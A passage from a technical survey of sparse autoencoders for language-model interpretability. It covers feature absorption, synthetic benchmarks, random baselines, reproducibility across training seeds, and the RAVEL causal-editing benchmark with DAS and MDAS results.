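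Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8 per cent and the rest 64.1 per cent. The gap is small but appeared in 65 per cent of the SAEs. It was widest for BatchTopK (5.9 points) and TopK (5.1 points), and not significant for JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. Dominant features also belonged to more near-duplicate pairs (directions with a cosine similarity above 0.7).

Some near-duplicate latents write almost the same direction but are active in different contexts, a pattern Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, one latent responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". In a sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Yet adding either direction to the activations raised the model's preference for the word "aim" by a similar amount, and the overall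 effects on its output had a cosine similarity of 0.94. The inputs that activate these latents suggest two features with separate meanings, even though their effects are nearly the same.

### What a one-to-many match shows

Fereidouni and colleagues found that larger dictionaries separate concepts better. Karvonen and colleagues found more absorption in larger dictionaries, and Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. These results are compatible because a wide dictionary has narrower features, each with a simpler meaning, so a broad concept needs more of them. Researchers disagree about whether needing more features per concept is a fault.

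Chanin and colleagues treat absorption as a defect of the SAE. In their artificial data, where the true features are known, the SAE fails to recover them. Matryoshka SAEs also show much less absorption than other types of SAE in the same language model, so absorption can't simply be a property of the model.

Some concepts may need several latents because they have several dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so a place's position reduces to two features. Dog breeds are mutually exclusive, so they reduce as well. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other at every point.

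The sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from representing a circle by its two coordinates. Since latents can't be negative, the SAE would need four, pointing along the positive and negative axes, with two active at almost every point. For a circle of radius 1, the penalty at angle $\theta$ would be $\lambda(|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|)$, which averages $1.27\lambda$. With a single latent pointing straight at the position, it would be only $\lambda$. The penalty is therefore lower with many latents around the circle, each covering a small arc.

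To find features that span several latents, Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shape of the result. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Interventions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use the circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. On this reading, when a k-sparse probe needs several latents to identify the day of the week, those latents are parts of a single feature in the model.

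The days of the week may be a weaker example than they looked. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations around the circle at an early layer. The output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if the model had seven separate states. On a continuous circle, a point between Tuesday and Wednesday should mean something, such as late on Tuesday. But stating a time of day moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as much. Pushing the activations towards the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted. In ordinary web text, the activations also clustered at the seven days and left the gaps empty. Seven latents, one for each day, may therefore be a reasonable description, although they leave out the days'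 circular order. Gupta and colleagues tested only days of the week, so other curved representations could still be continuous.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) doubt that a concept has a correct number of latents. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further. They tested whether SAEs approach such a set as they get larger.

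One way to look for omissions is to add single latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent contains something the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the two SAEs overlap. Latents whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with everything in the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction, which shows that small SAEs leave things out. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half the size, including one for the phrase "make sure".

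Large sparse dictionaries can combine separate concepts in a single latent. For example, if objects come in three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe them all, one for each colour and each shape, with two active for a blue square. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours them if the dictionary has room. The larger dictionary is less disentangled, because each latent depends on both colour and shape, and detecting blue takes three latents.

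To see whether this happens in a real model, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a first, which had 49,152 latents. The second had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. But sums of these parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The decomposition also does not establish that the model itself handles "German" and "scientist" separately when it processes Einstein's name.

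Leask and colleagues advise choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, and are unsure whether canonical units exist. Their argument fits the two L latents, since either level of detail could be the useful one. But the S latent doesn't fire on "short", and "starts with S, except for 'short'" isn't a sensible concept at any level of detail. A user who relied on the latent's label would have no warning of the exception.

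## Tests with known features, random baselines and repeated training

Chanin and colleagues could tell that absorption was an error in their artificial data because they had chosen the four true features. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so a feature that matches a human concept may be an artifact of the SAE's training rather than something the model uses. Researchers check for this by building activations from known features, comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones, and training the same SAE repeatedly to see whether it learns the same features each time.

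### Activations built from known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial data on a much larger scale. Their standard model, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 feature directions in a space of 768 dimensions. It generates each activation vector in four steps:

1. Draw which features are active. The commonest has a probability of 40 per cent and the rarest 0.05 per cent, and the draws are correlated, so some features tend to occur together.
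2. Give each active feature $i$ a positive strength $c_i$, typically between 4 and 5.
3. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees, as "golden retriever" falls under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". A feature can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of a parent can be active at a time.
4. Add the results together, $a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $b$ is a fixed offset.

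About 34 features are active at once. The hierarchy makes absorption possible, the correlations make an SAE more likely to merge features, and fitting 16,384 directions into 768 dimensions requires superposition.

Two scores compare an SAE with the true features. The one for directions is an MCC, the average cosine similarity between each decoder direction and its matched true direction. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, and the average covers only matched pairs, so the 12,288 unmatched features don't lower the score. Random directions would score about 0.15, because that is the typical cosine similarity between a random direction in this space and the closest of the 16,384 features.

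The score for firing is the average F1 over all latents, with each latent treated as a detector of the true feature whose direction is closest to its own. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used both scores to check whether SAEs of higher true quality do better on other SAE benchmarks.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE. Matryoshka SAEs best matched the known features' directions and firing, with an F1 of about 0.88, but reconstructed the activations poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs scored similarly on all measures. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the activations best but matched the features' directions and firing poorly. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations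 even better but recovered the features less well, because they used accidental overlaps between directions to reduce their error.

Linear probes trained with labels on the same activations reached an F1 of 0.97, so the activations contained enough information to do better than the SAEs did. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the problem lies in the SAEs. Every feature in this test is a linear direction, so the results can't be explained by concepts that aren't linear directions, a common explanation for SAEs' failures on language models.

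The comparison slightly disadvantages the SAEs because they have only a quarter as many latents as there are features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because SAEs for language models are probably too small as well. An SAE whose directions exactly matched 4,096 of the true ones would still score 1, but training for reconstruction pushes a small SAE to mix several features into one latent, since this can lower its error. Chanin estimated the effect in a follow-up post, *Letting Claude Do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, where a decoder with 4,096 latents, trained on the true feature activations, reached an MCC of only about 0.87. The best of the original SAEs reached 0.78, so more than half of its shortfall from 1 may come from its small size and the reconstruction objective.

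The post also describes how the AI model Claude, running experiments in a loop, raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the probes. MCC rose only from 0.78 to 0.84. A latent can therefore be active almost exactly when it should be and still write in the wrong direction. If its unit-length direction has a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the true feature, the component perpendicular to that feature has a length of $\sqrt{1 - 0.84^2} \approx 0.54$. Increasing that latent would raise the intended feature but also change the activations in unrelated ways. Chanin suspects that some of the improvement is specific to this synthetic model, and the first attempts to transfer it to language models gave mixed results.

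### When good reconstruction hides missing features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used simpler data and got worse results. They generated 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions, with no hierarchy or correlation and an average of 20 active at once. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct number of active latents, so it was large enough to represent every feature. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

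When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found only 3. A TopK SAE found 99.9 per cent, so the features were recoverable from these data. The other three designs had learned dictionaries that reconstructed the activations fairly well but mostly didn't match the known features.

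Korznikov and colleagues then made the feature frequencies unequal, as they are in language models, with the rarest features active about three times in a million. All four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. Rare features contribute so little to the average error that leaving them out of an SAE barely increases it.

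These data are more crowded than SynthSAEBench-16k. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.036 in 768. When a feature is read by projecting the activations onto its direction, the other active features add noise of about 44 per cent of its strength in the smaller space, compared with about 21 per cent in SynthSAEBench-16k. The figure of 7 to 9 per cent therefore shows what can happen despite a respectable reconstruction score, but it is not an estimate for language models.

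The ranking of SAE types isn't settled either. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka had the worst directions of the four types and TopK had the best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka to be the best, though they didn't report results for plain TopK. The two teams used different training settings and somewhat different scores for directions, and either difference could explain the reversal.

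### Partial ground truth in real networks

Board games provide exact labels for a network that has learned its own representation. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, trained SAEs on the activations of models that predict moves in chess and Othello. The rules determine the position after every move, so the researchers knew whether, for example, there was a knight on F3. They measured how well the best latent detected each fact, and how much of the board they could reconstruct from latents that detected facts with high precision. Linear probes did better than the SAEs on both measures. However, the researchers chose which facts to list, and the network may represent the board in terms of different facts.

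Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a supervised dictionary for a single task, in which GPT-2 Small should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They used labels to compute a direction for each value of a few attributes, including the two names and their order. Sums of these directions approximated the activations well, and exchanging one direction for another changed the model's answer as intended. A sparse, controllable decomposition therefore exists for the task, which makes the dictionary a fair standard for SAEs. The SAEs found interpretable features but gave less control over the model than the supervised dictionary did.

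### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real activations, where the true features are unknown. If a high score shows that an SAE has learned a model's features, an SAE that training can't fully adjust should score much lower. They built three such baselines for Gemma-2-2B, each with 73,728 latents:

- The **frozen decoder** has random output directions that never change. Training adjusts only the encoder, so each latent can still learn when to be active.
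- The **soft-frozen decoder** also starts with random output directions, but training can turn each one as long as it keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder is free.
- The **frozen encoder** reads the activations along random directions that never change. Training can adjust only the thresholds for activity and what each latent writes.

The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, averaged over three runs. Sparse probing is the accuracy of a probe on one latent. Causal editing measures whether exchanging latents between two inputs changes one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing the others. The next section describes this test.

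| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also had one language model describe each latent and another use the description to predict which texts activate it. On this measure of interpretability, the predictions were 87 per cent accurate for the best baseline and 90 per cent for the trained SAE. The other headline comparisons, with the baseline first, are 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The baseline scores don't all come from the same baseline. The frozen decoder nearly matches the trained SAE on probing and does far worse on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse.

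The frozen decoder's good probing score is not very surprising, because a probe uses only the latents' values and this baseline still has a trained encoder. The researchers also drew its decoder directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the directions weren't purely random. Since the baseline scores well without training those directions, a good probing score is no evidence about what a latent adds to the reconstructed activations.

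The frozen encoder is a better test of probing. Its accuracy of 0.64 is about what Karvonen and colleagues got from single coordinates of the same model's activations. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some latents will correlate with a concept by chance when there are tens of thousands of them. An SAE's probing accuracy is therefore better judged against roughly 0.65 than against the 0.5 of random guessing.

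The soft-frozen decoder is less constrained than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that any particular feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of a random starting direction. This rules out close matches, but not partial ones. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ in any perpendicular direction, and in 2,304 dimensions nearly every feature is almost perpendicular to a given random vector. Each latent can therefore learn a direction with a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to a real feature. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces this component to 0.31. When the limit was tightened, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. These small drops suggest that the scores are fairly insensitive to the directions, but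 the soft-frozen result doesn't show that random directions are enough for editing.

Another problem with the editing score is that an edit with no effect scores about 0.5, because the score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. One frozen baseline on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. The near-ties on that model and on a later layer of Gemma are weak evidence about random directions, because even the trained SAEs scored barely above 0.5. On the layer in the table, the trained SAE scored 0.22 above 0.5 and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above.

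Across three model layers, trained SAEs also did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 tests of explained variance, 21 of 30 tests of probing and 20 of 30 tests of editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. They recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE report the same scores for all three baselines.

### Training the same SAE again

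Korznikov and colleagues found that after 5 per cent of training, most of one SAE's decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting points, yet the SAE already explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end. If directions stayed near their starting points throughout training, SAEs with different initial weights would learn different features. If the features are identifiable, repeated runs should find the same ones, though the latents may be in a different order.

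Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They found the best one-to-one matching between the two sets of latents, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

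The two SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their latents, and the figure was 30 per cent for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE had no partner in any of the other eight. Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Many unshared latents were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity with a score of 0.87. Its nearest partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. Whether an SAE learns an interpretable feature can therefore depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not list the features that the model truly uses.

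Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and, for each feature in one SAE, counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. The average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of runs. About 52 per cent of features were stable, which they defined as reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs, and 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. These figures are higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the model and the dictionary differ, and partly because the test does not compare encoders.

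Removing the unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed. The unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Their descriptions mentioned substrings more often than those of stable features (39 per cent against 11 per cent) and phrases less often.

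This test also detects a failure that descriptions can miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, descriptions still predicted some features' activity well, but few features recurred across seeds. Soft-frozen decoders should fail similarly. If two of their latents start from unrelated random directions and both turn as far as they can towards the same feature, their cosine similarity will be only about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$.

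### Different features in the same subspace

A feature that doesn't reappear when an SAE is retrained may still reflect real structure in the model. Suppose several of the model's features lie in a single plane. Four latents that point up, down, left and right can reconstruct any point in the plane, and so can the same four rotated by 30 degrees. The plane is identifiable, but different sets of directions may fit the data equally well. The same problem arises when an SAE covers a circle with many latents, because the arc each latent covers can begin anywhere.

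Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 of them unrelated directions and put the other 20 in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs and matched the true directions poorly, so the SAEs identified those features only up to mixing within the group.

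Something similar may happen in GPT-2. The unstable features of each SAE occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions of one seed's unstable set described other seeds' unstable sets well. But the unstable sets had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, about 60 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. That is far more than the two dimensions of a plane, and subspaces that large overlap considerably by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their results don't show that every unstable feature arises this way.

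A linear probe can still decode a concept from such a block. Changing one latent is riskier, because its direction is an arbitrary mixture that would differ if the model were trained with another seed.

### Whether more data would help

Too little training data could also cause SAEs trained with different seeds to learn different features. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first but levelled off at about 8 per cent.

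*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. It uses Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Training tokens | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Shared with the reference, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
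| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction and probing accuracy were often close to the reference even with the smaller amounts of data. An SAE can therefore perform almost as well as the reference on these tests while sharing few of its features. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes a more extreme case, in which reconstruction appeared to have converged but the similarity between decoder directions from different seeds was within 1.5 per cent of that expected from random dictionaries.

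Ghosh and colleagues measured agreement between SAEs trained on different amounts of data, not between SAEs trained with different seeds. Two of the three example feature pairs they print have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different weights. Some of the agreement may therefore come from starting with the same weights, and SAEs with different seeds might agree less.

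They also prove that, as the dataset grows, an SAE trained on a fixed random fraction of it converges to the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training finds an optimal solution and that the features are identifiable, meaning that all optimal solutions contain the same features, apart from their order. More data reduces sampling error but doesn't single out one dictionary when several fit equally well.

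### Agreement without correctness

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, call for more attention to whether features are consistent. But consistent features can still be the wrong ones, and some types of SAE gain consistency at the expense of reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues found these differences on GPT-2, with about 60 latents active in each case:

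| SAE | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE is the most consistent but has the worst reconstruction. Combining runs may avoid this trade-off. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several TopK SAEs, kept those that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable and had nearly the original reconstruction quality.

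Neither approach would remove an error that the training objective favours, such as absorption. Independent runs could all learn the S latent that does not activate on "short", and it would count as stable even though its label would be wrong in every run.

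## Swapping a feature between inputs: the RAVEL benchmark

The causal editing test that Korznikov and colleagues ran on trained and partly random SAEs comes from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). RAVEL stands for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models. An attribute is a fact about an entity, such as the continent a city is in.

### One swap, step by step

An interchange intervention sets a feature to the value it has on another input. It is a do-operation on part of the network, and the new value comes from a second run of the same model. Suppose a researcher has a feature that may represent a city's continent. The test goes like this:

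1. Run the model on a source prompt, "Tokyo is a large city", and save the activations at the token "Tokyo" in one layer.
2. Run the model on a base prompt, "Paris is in the continent of", as far as the same layer, and take the activations at "Paris".
3. Convert both vectors into features. Give Paris's continent feature the value it has for Tokyo, keep Paris's other features, and convert the result back into activations.
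4. Let the remaining layers run. If the feature carries the continent, the model should now continue with "Asia" instead of "Europe".
5. Make the same swap in the prompt "People in Paris speak". The model should still continue with "French" and not "Japanese".

If a name spans several tokens, the swap happens at the last token, where the model has probably gathered its information about the entity.

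Because the new value comes from a real input, the feature can normally take it. But the edited vector combines Tokyo's continent with Paris's other features, and the model may never have computed a vector like it. The combination can also be impossible, such as a French city in Asia. Testing such a combination is fair if the model looks up a city's country and continent separately, because either can then change alone. But if the model derives the continent from the country, no edit to the country feature could leave the continent unchanged.

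### Scoring the swaps

Let $x$ be a prompt about entity $E$, $x'$ a source prompt about entity $E'$, and $\mathrm{II}(F, x, x')$ the model's answer to $x$ after feature $F$ takes its value from $x'$. Write $A_E$ for the value of attribute $A$ for $E$, so that the continent of Paris is Europe. The first score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended:

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A, F) = \Pr\big[\mathrm{II}(F, x, x') = A_{E'}\big]$$

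where $x$ asks about $A$. The second is the share of swaps that leave another attribute alone, averaged over the set $\mathcal{B}$ of other attributes:

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A, F) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{B \in \mathcal{B}} \Pr\big[\mathrm{II}(F, x_B, x') = B_E\big]$$

where $x_B$ asks about $B$. The overall score is their average:

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A, F) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{Cause}(A, F) + \mathrm{Iso}(A, F)\big]$$

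Here are invented answers after four swaps of a supposed continent feature:

| Base city | Source city | Continent (should change) | Language (should stay) | Country (should stay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Tokyo | Asia | French | France |
| Rome | Cairo | Africa | Italian | Egypt (wrong) |
| Seoul | Berlin | Asia (wrong) | Korean | South Korea |
| Lima | Beijing | Asia | Chinese (wrong) | China (wrong) |

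Three of the four continents changed correctly, so Cause is 0.75. The language stayed the same in three of the four swaps and the country in two, so Iso is $(0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625$. The Disentangle score is about 0.69.

An edit that completely turns Paris into Tokyo has a Cause of 1 and an Iso of 0, so it scores 0.5, the same as an edit that does nothing. Doing nothing can score higher, because when two cities share a continent, the answer the edit should produce is the same as the original one.

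### Entities and held-out data

RAVEL covers five types of entity:

| Type | Number | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 3,552 | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureates | 928 | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Verbs | 986 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular |
| Physical objects | 563 | Category, colour, size, texture |
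| Occupations | 799 | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

For each model, Huang and colleagues keep the entities and prompts on which it is most accurate, since a swap can't show how a model stores a fact it hasn't learned. For Llama2-7B this left 2,800 entities, and the model answered between 94 and 97 per cent of the prompts correctly. Some source prompts elicit an attribute, and others are Wikipedia sentences that only mention the entity.

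RAVEL holds out data in two ways. The entity split uses half of the entities to find the features, a quarter to tune and a quarter to test, with the same prompt wordings throughout. The context split divides the wordings in the same proportions and keeps the entities fixed.

### Learning which directions to swap

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds a feature by trial swaps. It starts with $k$ random directions at right angles to one another, which form the rows of a matrix $R$. If $h$ is the base activation vector and $h'$ the source vector, the edited vector is

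$$h_{\text{new}} = h + R^{\top}(Rh' - Rh)$$

The product $Rh$ gives the position of $h$ along each of the $k$ directions. The formula replaces those positions with the source's and leaves the part of $h$ at right angles to them unchanged. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with values $(3, 1)$ for Paris and $(-1, 2)$ for Tokyo, and $R$ is the single direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. Paris's position along it is 2.6 and Tokyo's is 1.0, so the edit subtracts 1.6 times the direction from Paris's vector and gives $(2.04, -0.28)$. Swapping this one direction changes both neurons, and swapping whole neurons could not produce the same vector.

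After each trial swap, DAS compares the model's answer with the intended one and adjusts the directions to make the intended answer more likely. The model's weights stay fixed. The original training objective rewards only successful changes to the target attribute, so it doesn't discourage changes to other attributes. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version, MDAS, which also rewards leaving those attributes unchanged.

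They compared DAS and MDAS with six alternatives:

- Full replacement swaps the entire activation vector.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the directions along which the activations vary most.
- The SAE has 16,384 latents, and its training data were the activations for Wikipedia sentences that mention the entities. For both PCA and the SAE, a sparse linear classifier that predicts the attribute picks which components to swap.
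- An adversarial probe finds the directions whose removal makes the attribute hardest for a linear classifier to predict.
- A learned mask selects individual neurons to swap and, like DAS, trains on swaps. It also has a multi-task version.

### Scores on Llama2-7B

The table gives Disentangle scores in per cent, averaged over the five entity types. The last two columns break down the results for unseen cities.

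| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts | Cause, cities | Iso, cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | – |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 35.2 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| Neuron mask | 52.2 | 49.8 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| Multi-task neuron mask | 53.7 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

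The SAE and the adversarial probe did no better overall than leaving the model alone, which scores about 50. Full replacement did worse, probably because some information about the entity had already reached later tokens in earlier layers, so even a complete swap didn't always change the answer. The two methods trained to avoid side effects scored higher than their single-task versions. For cities, MDAS changed the target attribute less often than DAS but disturbed the other attributes far less.

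The probe's result was weak even though ordinary linear probes predicted every attribute almost perfectly on the context split. Being able to predict an attribute therefore didn't mean having a feature that could change only that attribute. The same entities appear in training and testing on this split, so the ordinary probes could have succeeded by identifying the entity. On unseen entities, probes at layer 7 predicted a city's continent with an accuracy of 0.96 and its country with 0.78, but a verb's past tense with 0.00.

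Huang and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions swapped, from about 1 per cent of the feature space to about half. Larger swaps generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. MDAS had the best trade-off and scored high with only about 4 per cent of the dimensions. For most attributes, though, DAS and MDAS did best with more, often 512 or 2,048 of Llama2-7B's 4,096 dimensions. The country also became easier to separate as the model processed the prompt, with MDAS's Iso score for that feature rising from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

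### Attributes that no method separated

Swapping any city feature that DAS had learned also tended to change the continent and the time zone. For example, changing the continent changed the time zone 62 per cent of the time. MDAS removed most of these side effects, but none of the five supervised methods, including MDAS, could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude.

Country and language are strongly related, so their entanglement isn't surprising. Latitude and longitude are only weakly correlated, so correlation in the data is a poor explanation for their entanglement. But both are given in degrees, so the model may handle them with the same mechanism.

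Such pairs are hard to see in the headline scores because Iso averages over the other attributes. If changing a city's latitude always changed its longitude and nothing else, Iso would still be 80 per cent. MDAS's latitude feature had an Iso of 91.4 per cent on unseen cities. If all its failures involved longitude, it would have disrupted 43 per cent of the answers about longitude, close to the 47.6 per cent of latitudes it changed successfully. Träuble and colleagues found the same problem in image models, where scores averaged over many factors concealed one badly entangled pair.

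Verbs were harder still. On unseen verbs, MDAS had an average Iso of 90.2 but a Cause of only 8.8, so swapping its features changed almost nothing. Swapping DAS's past-tense feature in effect replaced the whole verb, with a Cause of 92.0 and an Iso of 11.9. A verb's past tense and third-person singular both depend on which verb it is, so a model probably has no separate representation of the past tense that could be swapped without changing the other form.

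### What a low score can mean

A low score has at least three possible causes: the method may have chosen poor features, the model may tie the attributes together, or reconstruction errors may have distorted the activations. The last is a particular problem for SAEs, because an SAE's output differs from the original activations even before anyone swaps a feature. DAS avoids this problem because it only rotates the activation space, and a rotation can be undone exactly.

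Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, give enough detail to tell these causes apart. They used 40 cities with single-token names whose country and continent GPT-2 Small could give after seeing five examples. For each type of feature, they trained a mask to select which features to swap to change the country and keep the continent, or the reverse. They tested four public SAEs, one from OpenAI, one by Joseph Bloom and two from Apollo Research. The table shows the results, in per cent, of changing the country at layer 1. The last column gives the share of correct answers when the reconstruction replaced the activations without a swap.

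| Features | Country changed | Continent kept | Disentangle | Correct without a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 100 |
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 95 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 56 |
| Apollo SAE, first version | 84 | 24 | 54 | 67 |
| Apollo SAE, second version | 86 | 33 | 59 | 1 |

The Bloom SAE's low score says little about its features, since its reconstruction alone had already destroyed nearly half of the correct answers. The OpenAI SAE has no such excuse. Its reconstruction preserved 95 per cent of them, and DAS's success suggests that the model keeps the two attributes in separable directions. The fault therefore probably lies with the SAE's features or with the mask's choice among them. (The last row is puzzling, because an SAE whose reconstruction leaves 1 per cent of answers correct shouldn't be able to change the country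 successfully 86 per cent of the time.)

Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that the best SAE only matched the neurons, but the neurons may not have separated the attributes at all. The mask swapped 89 per cent of the neurons to change the country and 12 per cent to change the continent. In both cases, about 96 per cent of the answers about countries were correct, and just under half of those about continents. Swapping the whole city in the first case and nothing in the second would give the same figures if just under half of the pairs of cities shared a continent. A score near 70 would then be equivalent to the usual 50.

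### SAEBench and MIB

Karvonen and colleagues adapted RAVEL for SAEBench. They used only cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes each, and left out hard cases such as verbs and latitude. Huang and colleagues chose SAE latents with a classifier that predicts the attribute. Karvonen and colleagues instead learned a mask from swaps, as Chaudhary and Geiger did. They trained it for both Cause and Iso on 7,000 examples and tested it on 3,000 others.

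Karvonen and colleagues also tried to limit the damage from reconstruction by adding back the error, the part of the original activations that the SAE fails to reproduce. This often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02, so they leave the error out. The score may drop because the error for Paris contains information about France, which works against a swap meant to move Paris to Japan.

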